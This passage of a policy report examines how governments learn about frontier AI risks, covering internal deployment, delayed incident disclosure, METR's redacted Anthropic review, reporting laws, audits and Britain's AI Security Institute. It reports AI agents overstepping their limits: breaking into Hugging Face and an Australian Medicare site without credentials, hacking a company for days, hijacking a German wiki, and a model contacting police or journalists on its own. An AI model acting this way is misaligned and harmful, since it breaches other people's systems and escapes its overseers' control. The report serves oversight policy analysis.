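Kosiba's remarks in August had left unclear whether the programme was running. The messages show that officials were clearing trusted partners for early access to a covered model. They began on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was finished. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. Developers were therefore telling the White House who their customers were, which is more than CAISI's testing agreements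 are known to require.

The secrecy provision comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share threat data. The government is now using the provision to withhold the names of companies that may see a new AI model early. Protect Democracy also asked for the framework's legal authority, and the only record the government cited was the draft order from May.

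As of early December 2026, the framework is in use but unpublished. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold it. The public does not know where the NSA has set its threshold, which models have passed it, or whether any developer has declined to take part. In his Lawfare article, Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has the most to lose if it does, because its AI Security Institute tested Fable before launch and relies on American companies for early access to the strongest models.

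## What happens inside AI companies and how late outsiders learn of it

CAISI and the NSA test a new model as its developer prepares to release it. By then the developer's staff have usually been using it for a while, and the training and experiments that produced it are over. Several serious AI incidents of 2026 happened in that earlier period, and outsiders learned of some only months later.

### Internal deployment

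*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a prototype, the system already does useful work. For example, an Anthropic engineer who has an unreleased Claude model write code for the next model is using an internally deployed system.

Companies often run their internal AI systems with fewer safeguards, because the users are employees and a model that refuses requests is less useful for research. They may also let the model read private code, change software or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. The comparison below follows Kwon and Casper.

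| | Released product | Internally deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers and outside researchers | Employees and other AI systems |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, filters, usage limits | Often reduced |
| Changes | Fairly stable versions | Continuous, with no release date |
| What a regulator can learn from | User reports, independent research, press coverage, rivals' scrutiny | What the company chooses to disclose |

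Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the case when they say that internal deployment produces no outside signals. Employees sometimes talk to journalists, and an agent that breaks into someone else's computer leaves traces there. But these signals come after something has gone wrong, and they don't indicate when a well-behaved system is becoming much more capable.

Regulators also have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. California law already requires large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but officials do not receive the underlying test data and cannot independently check the summaries.

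### What a test before release can miss

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an AI model can endanger the public without ever going on sale. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as training ends. An employee can misuse the model, and an AI agent can pursue a goal that nobody gave it, even during training. METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent harm by customers.

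In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the maximum hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, when the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cited the breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing, before release.

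OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on a company until well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to the news agency behind iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. If they are right, the victim knew before the developer did. A developer has records of what its agents do, but it learns little from them unless a person or program reads them in time.

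In another case, OpenAI seems to have known about an incident without disclosing it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks.

American officials would have trouble finding an agency to investigate such an incident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no government body had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent.

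### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

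The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data without an account or password.

OpenAI and the Australian government both said there was no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). They seemed to disagree about whether it had written files to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had, and OpenAI's public account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia more about this than it told the public. In an e-mail that came out later, it had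 mentioned a small test file that the agent created and read back.

The dates show where the time went:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the e-mail | 84 |
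| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese criticises OpenAI in public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so for up to 54 days it may not have known what its agent had done. Only better monitoring could have shortened that part of the delay, because a duty to report known incidents would not yet have applied.

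The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI had a written record of a flaw in a government server, and the people who could fix it did not know about it. The company may have needed time to check its findings or to deal with other incidents from the same review, but it could have warned them about the flaw before it finished investigating. In 2020 FireEye announced its own breach within about two weeks of the first alert, though FireEye was a victim and wanted help finding the attacker, while OpenAI had to report that the intruder was its own product.

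The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had written to a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

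Services Australia also seems to have missed the intrusion on its own server, much as nine American agencies missed the SolarWinds hackers on theirs. It might have found evidence on its own machines but did not, which is partly why it depended on OpenAI to tell it.

General knowledge of the danger did not help either. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's counterpart to the NSA, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of AI agents. The Medicare breach had happened five weeks earlier, and the agency's colleagues in Canberra did not learn of it for another seven weeks.

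Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Hollingworth added that the problem might extend to three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. The breach also strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it wants to introduce in 2027.

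### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Unlike a cyber break-in, which has a victim who may notice and complain, faster research at an AI company hurts nobody outside at the time, so nobody reports it. Governments still have reason to care, because faster research leaves them less time to prepare for each new ability. If AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, each speed-up could lead to another.

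Outsiders can sometimes use what a company publishes to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). Some colleagues disagreed, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

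METR later studied the question from inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica notes that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to internal systems.

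The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose in two periods:

acceleration = (rise per month since October 2025) ÷ (rise per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Drawing also on the interviews and other data, METR judged the overall figure to be "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

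Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is barely a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and scores on many of the benchmarks are near the maximum, so they may not reliably predict performance on messier work.

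METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI would have raised Anthropic's speed by 80% if the company now moves twice as fast as before, but by only about 24% if it moves 1.3 times as fast. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

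Readers cannot check most of the findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, which is more than it usually learns about a company's research.

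The redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. That uncertainty is also a reason to let other specialists see the evidence, since they might interpret it differently.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but dropped this halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR had no power to insist. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

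### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic's public risk report in August had already acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

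The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have thought the company was some way short of a doubling, when its own figures put it just below one. The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

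METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

These criticisms exist because Anthropic let METR conduct a review and publish its findings. A developer that never invites outside reviewers may look better as a result. A government that judges companies by their publicly known problems would therefore penalise the more open companies.

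### The reasons for withholding

Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible for the material METR described. A rival that knew which problems slow Anthropic down, and how much Anthropic had gained from better algorithms, would have a good idea where to spend its money. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast have a reason to keep such information from spreading, but a company would also want to protect it for purely commercial reasons. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive counted.

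The argument is much weaker when applied to telling a government in confidence. No government office competes with Anthropic to train frontier models, and METR's visit showed that a company can share its evidence with selected outsiders without publishing it. Other industries do this routinely. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, and that inspectors work inside nuclear plants with live monitoring data.

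On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

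Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the evidence, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne is right in principle, though Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians. It would be safer to send the evidence to Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on unreleased models. White's letter mentions that partnership but does not say whether the institute, or any other government body, has seen the evidence.

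Security justifies silence better in some cases than in others. Nobody should publish a flaw in a government server before its owner has fixed it. METR, in its 2025 argument for more openness, likewise accepted that a company may delay announcing a dangerous ability, as researchers do with unpatched flaws. But those researchers first tell the owner privately, so this practice called for telling Services Australia early. Spies might target a government store of company secrets, which is a reason to share only what officials need and to protect it well.

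White notes in the letter that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. That makes the refusal harder to defend, because officials could not enforce such a limit without measuring the speed, and Anthropic has withheld key measures of it. Byrne has asked for the unredacted report by 11 December.

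## Which rules fit when a government knows less than the industry it oversees

Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside, then decided how much of the result the public and a British parliamentary committee could read. Governments have mostly accepted voluntary arrangements like this with AI developers, as they did with companies under cyber attack, but an AI developer may have much more to lose by sharing information.

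### Why companies cooperated on cyber threats

Companies joined the NSA's and CISA's programmes for benefits such as threat indicators, the names of attackers and free security services. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also removed much of the legal risk of sharing. A bank that reported a malicious address gave away nothing it wanted to keep secret, and both the bank and the government wanted to stop the hacker behind it.

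Cooperation was still patchy, and many members left CISA's automated feed. The government turned to mandates where it most needed reports. Pentagon contracts require suppliers to report certain breaches, and in 2022 Congress told CISA to write a similar rule for critical infrastructure.

AI developers and the state face the same attacker when foreign spies try to steal a model's weights, so the voluntary approach used for cyber threats should carry over well. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that the government could share intelligence with developers. It could also give them more access to its staff-vetting programmes and its penetration testers, who attack a system with the owner's permission to find weak points. A developer has good reason to accept this help, because it would lose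 its most valuable property if the spies succeeded.

Officials and developers don't face a common enemy when they assess what a new model can do. Both want to keep the model from causing a disaster, but most of the harm from one would fall on strangers, while the developer would bear most of the cost of a delayed launch.

### When a developer gains by keeping quiet

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that sharing a test result with the government is worth $2 million to a developer, in free expert testing and official goodwill, and that a delayed launch would cost it $50 million. If p is the chance that the result leads to a delay, a developer that cares only about money will share it when

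p × $50 million < $2 million

which means when p is below 4%.

| Test result | Chance of a delay | Expected cost of sharing | Does the developer share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor jailbreak | 1% | $0.5 million | Yes |
| A moderate hacking ability | 10% | $5 million | No |
| A serious hacking ability | 30% | $15 million | No |

In a voluntary partnership, a government can hear about a minor jailbreak but not about a model's serious hacking ability. The partnership may still look healthy because the developer keeps sending results.

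A legal duty to report changes the developer's calculation by adding a fine for hiding a result. If the fine is F and the chance of being caught is q, the developer shares the result when p × $50 million is less than $2 million + q × F. For the serious hacking ability, the fine would have to exceed $26 million if the developer had a 50% chance of being caught. If letting employees speak up safely raised that chance to 90%, a fine of about $14.4 million would be enough.

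Real developers are less calculating than this. Anthropic itself announced the dangers of Mythos Preview, and both Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses they found in encryption. Their staff may care about the public, and a company that warns people can gain a reputation for honesty or for powerful models.

Still, Egan and colleagues give two examples of how candour can hurt. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 often tried to contact the police or journalists about a user's serious misconduct when test prompts encouraged it to take initiative. Critics attacked the company, although several rivals' models sometimes did the same in later tests. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because liability and regulation might follow.

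### Keeping the exchange voluntary

The best argument for voluntary exchange is that it can change quickly. Egan and colleagues note that an ordinary federal regulation can take two to three years. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, promising independent audits and "robust internal controls". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

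In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step toward self-regulation, though with questions left open. The accord's main weakness is that it is a moral obligation, as the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates, and nobody can enforce that in court. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but its statement is not a law.

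Egan and colleagues would keep the voluntary system and have a compulsory one ready in case it fails. That failure would be hard to detect, because a developer that has stopped sharing bad news looks the same from outside as one that has none. CAISI's own tests might expose a large omission, but only in a model the developer has handed over.

The trigger for compulsory rules should therefore be something officials can see for themselves, such as a refused test, a missed deadline, or an incident that outsiders revealed before the company did. The voluntary system has already failed by that last measure at least once, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and outsiders revealed it before OpenAI did.

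### Duties to report and protection for employees

In September 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law of this kind. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law first makes companies produce evidence for later rules because lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or may act too late if they wait. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

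The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The three sets of rules differ most in their deadlines and fines:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
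| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the invented example, California's maximum fine would be far too small to make a purely selfish developer report the serious hacking ability. The European fine would be large enough, at $900 million (3% of $30 billion in sales). A company caught hiding something also suffers bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, so a small fine may deter more than the amount alone would.

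In the Medicare breach, a 72-hour reporting limit, counted from the day OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, would have moved the company's warning from 10 September to 15 August at the latest. But California's definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered a breach that physically hurt nobody. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California rather than Canberra. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

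Employees can tell the government some of what it doesn't know, because they are often the first to notice a danger. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but building a dangerous model may not be illegal. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's paperwork made staff give up whistleblower rewards and tell the company if they contacted regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these terms after a public outcry.

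Egan and colleagues want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in May 2025. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill was still in committee in November 2025. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

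Companies object that state laws will form a patchwork. Commentators counted up to 700 proposed AI bills in the states in 2024, although critics say they used a very broad definition. A start-up might struggle to follow fifty different laws, but the reporting laws apply to a handful of rich developers, and New York and Illinois have largely followed California. A single federal law with the same duties would answer the objection better than no duties at all.

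Another objection is that regulation drives AI companies away. Egan and colleagues point to Europe, where organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but 5.2% in 2024. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so they cannot have directly caused the fall. Older rules on data and the prospect of new rules may have contributed. However, reporting an incident costs a developer little compared with training a model.

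The federal government could also demand some of this information under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to impose his reporting duty. It carried out 17 industry assessments under the act between 2018 and 2024. But Congress let most of the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and had not renewed it a month later. Critics also thought Biden had stretched a defence law too far, which is a reason for Congress to put the duty in a separate law.

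### Approval before release

Under a reporting duty, officials learn about a danger but cannot stop a launch. A law that required approval first would let them stop it, and that power would matter most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The law would also reverse the incentive in the example, because a developer would have to produce the evidence before it could sell its model.

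Supporters often cite aviation. Airlines wanted federal rules in the early 20th century because passengers were afraid to fly, and Herbert Hoover remarked in 1921 that no other industry favoured its own regulation. Egan and colleagues credit the Federal Aviation Administration, founded in 1958, with making flying safer and helping the industry grow. They also acknowledge that an aircraft, unlike an AI model, has one main use and fails in ways that everyone can see.

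The main objection is that a government official who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one can reject both, or approve whatever the company's own tests support. Rejecting too much can be harmful. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, even though nobody died at Three Mile Island.

In June 2026 the government's export controls, a crude way to stop a model, took two of Anthropic's models off the market. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days and argues for options between the two extremes. A law could, for example, let officials limit a model to vetted customers for a few weeks or set a deadline for the developer to fix a flaw.

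A narrow approval law could answer much of the objection if it covered only models that exceed a measured threshold, gave the government a fixed deadline, and allowed the release if the government missed it. It would still do nothing about models a company uses internally, and it would need testers both sides trusted.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the 2026 executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

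These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on developers, and several rely heavily on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch a technical error in the NSA's test, but might be less willing to say that the agency had set the threshold to suit itself.

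### Private auditors with inside access

A government could rely on private auditors, as it does for company accounts, instead of building all the expertise itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. The auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, records of decisions and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic withdrew evidence on that last point from METR's study. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which tests before release can miss.

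The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level, so an auditor today could miss a determined deception.

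Unlike public disclosure, an audit can protect a developer's trade secrets, because the auditor can read them and publish only a conclusion based on them. This would address Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's report, at least if the auditor had the right to decide what the conclusion said.

The history of accounting gives reason for caution. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning more from advising the company than from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They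 also call for alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor.

Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they might benefit from a law that required audits. That does not make their argument wrong, and these organisations have the most experience of the work. But so few people have that experience that it is a serious problem. If the audit industry grows quickly, many of its firms may do only superficial checks.

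The government may also learn nothing from an audit. Under the proposal, full reports go to a company's board and only "in some cases" to regulators. Under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement that went wrong at Enron. Officials would learn more from audits if the law gave them the full reports and let auditors warn them directly.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

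Britain has gone further than the United States in building expertise inside government. It founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 with an initial $134 million, and Egan and colleagues put the institute's funding for fiscal 2026 at $88 million. The institute has roughly 100 staff, about as many as the EU's AI Office.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has attracted leading technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000) a year. The best-paid job in the comparable part of NIST's budget paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. People therefore give up a lot of money to work for the British institute, but less than they would at CAISI.

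With this funding, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It has also published Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which evaluators in the United States and other countries now use.

In a 2026 evaluation of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed American model will appear in a freely downloadable model about half a year later.

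If closed models needed approval before release, a 30-day hold would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have before open models catch up, so it could give them a useful head start. A six-month review might end after a comparable open model was already available. The evaluation covers only two recent open models, and equal test scores do not prove that two models would be equally useful in a real attack. But the institute could do this work without any developer's permission, since anyone can download the open models and can usually pay to use the closed ones after release.

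The institute needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, and has not always received it. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused, since companies had agreed to such tests at a summit the year before.

The institute lost access again in September 2026, this time because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать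 ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. The White House withdrew the request after 17 days.

The request may not fully explain why Anthropic declined to submit the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Britain had the money, staff and skill to test the models, but no legal right to do so.

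*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of such a right, of compulsory incident reports and of any power to halt a release. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government is planning to change legislation and create a new system for responding to incidents, but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers as struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

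A British law might not be enough on its own, because most leading developers are in the United States or China, and a company could respond to a demand for early access by delaying its model's release in Britain. The British government has the expertise but limited power over these companies. The US government could pass a law that binds most of them, but it has let its own testing office stay small.

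### Does the technology make governments dependent?

Some of a government's dependence on industry comes from the technology itself. Only the developer has observed a model throughout its training, and a new version can make last month's test results out of date. Skilled testers are also scarce, partly because the same skills are worth more to a company that wants to improve its models.

The shortage of testers at CAISI is mostly a choice, because hiring more would cost little by the federal government's standards. Paying 100 testers $370,000 each, the top of OpenAI's advertised range, would cost $37 million, although the government could not match the company's equity. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year for CAISI, about 0.05% of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024.

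Governments also choose how much access to require from industry. The United States required developers to report on their largest models, but ended the requirement after fifteen months. The government regularly inspects factories and power stations that it could not build or run itself, because the law gives its inspectors the right to enter. Nothing about frontier AI prevents Congress from passing a similar law, though the technology may be harder to understand than a power station.

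### How dependence leads to regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. A regulator that learns about a technology mainly from the companies that sell it will tend to adopt their view of which risks matter and which rules are practical. If it also needs their permission to test a model, it has a reason to avoid offending them. METR admitted that it might lose access if it criticised a company's redactions, and a government tester under a voluntary agreement faces the same pressure.

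In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee called for better governance and more transparency in both the AI institute and its parent ministry. The committee also worried about competition, because developers of open and closed models were each lobbying for rules that suited them.

Ministers may also find it harder to be strict with AI companies whose contributions they rely on. In October 2026 the British government announced a biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. It makes sense for AI companies to help pay for a laboratory that could protect people from dangerous pathogens, but the full £200 million would be about three times the yearly budget of the AI Security Institute, which is a separate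 project.

Hiring people from AI developers makes a government less dependent on industry but adds to the risk of capture. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where a company is likely to have cut corners and can tell when an answer is evasive. They may also have friends at the company, own its shares, or hope to return to a job that pays twice as much.

The people who advise on AI rules, work for the companies and enforce the law come from the same small group, as the notes on contributors to *Trust but Verify* show. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another author has moved to California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that any of them changed a conclusion to please an employer, and California has gained an official who knows the law well.

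Refusing to hire such people would be worse, because the regulator would then depend even more on what companies told it. The regulator can sensibly require them to give up shares in a former employer, as Collin Burns did to join CAISI. It can also require officials to wait before joining a company they have tested, though the government may have to pay them during the wait. Higher salaries would make officials less eager to leave, too.

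Publishing results is probably the best protection, because it lets outsiders see whether an agency has been too gentle. CAISI no longer publishes results for American models.

In June 2026 the government shut down a leading developer's best models over the company's objections, which is hard to explain as regulatory capture. A government can know less than an industry and still treat it harshly. Ignorance may even encourage harsh treatment, since officials who cannot measure a danger have little to go on except suspicion.

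### Choosing between the options

Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They then rated four ways to make AI developers protect their systems:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Keeps the burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
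| Authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation and voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about security, such as protection against theft, so they apply only loosely to tests of what a model can do. The study also found that rules work less well when the body in charge lacks resources and expertise, or has no good way to check compliance. That is a strong argument against starting with an approval law, because today's CAISI would have trouble running it.

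Federal purchasing is an appealing middle course because the government could write reporting and testing duties into its contracts without a new law. But a developer can refuse those contracts. Anthropic lost its federal business in February after refusing the Pentagon's terms, and a rule that applied only to federal suppliers might then have missed one of the most important developers.

A government that knows less than the industry would do better to start with a law that makes developers report serious incidents and dangerous test results, protects employees who speak up, and gives government testers a right to examine the most capable models, including those used only internally. Officials do not need to know much about AI to write such a law, and they would learn from the reports and tests. It would also avoid giving them the power to block releases before they could use it well. If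 they gained that power later, it should first apply to open-weight models above a published threshold, because released weights cannot be recalled.

A legal duty might make developers less willing to help informally, but it can coexist with voluntary cooperation. Defence contractors have to report certain breaches to the Pentagon, and many also choose to work with the NSA's Collaboration Center.
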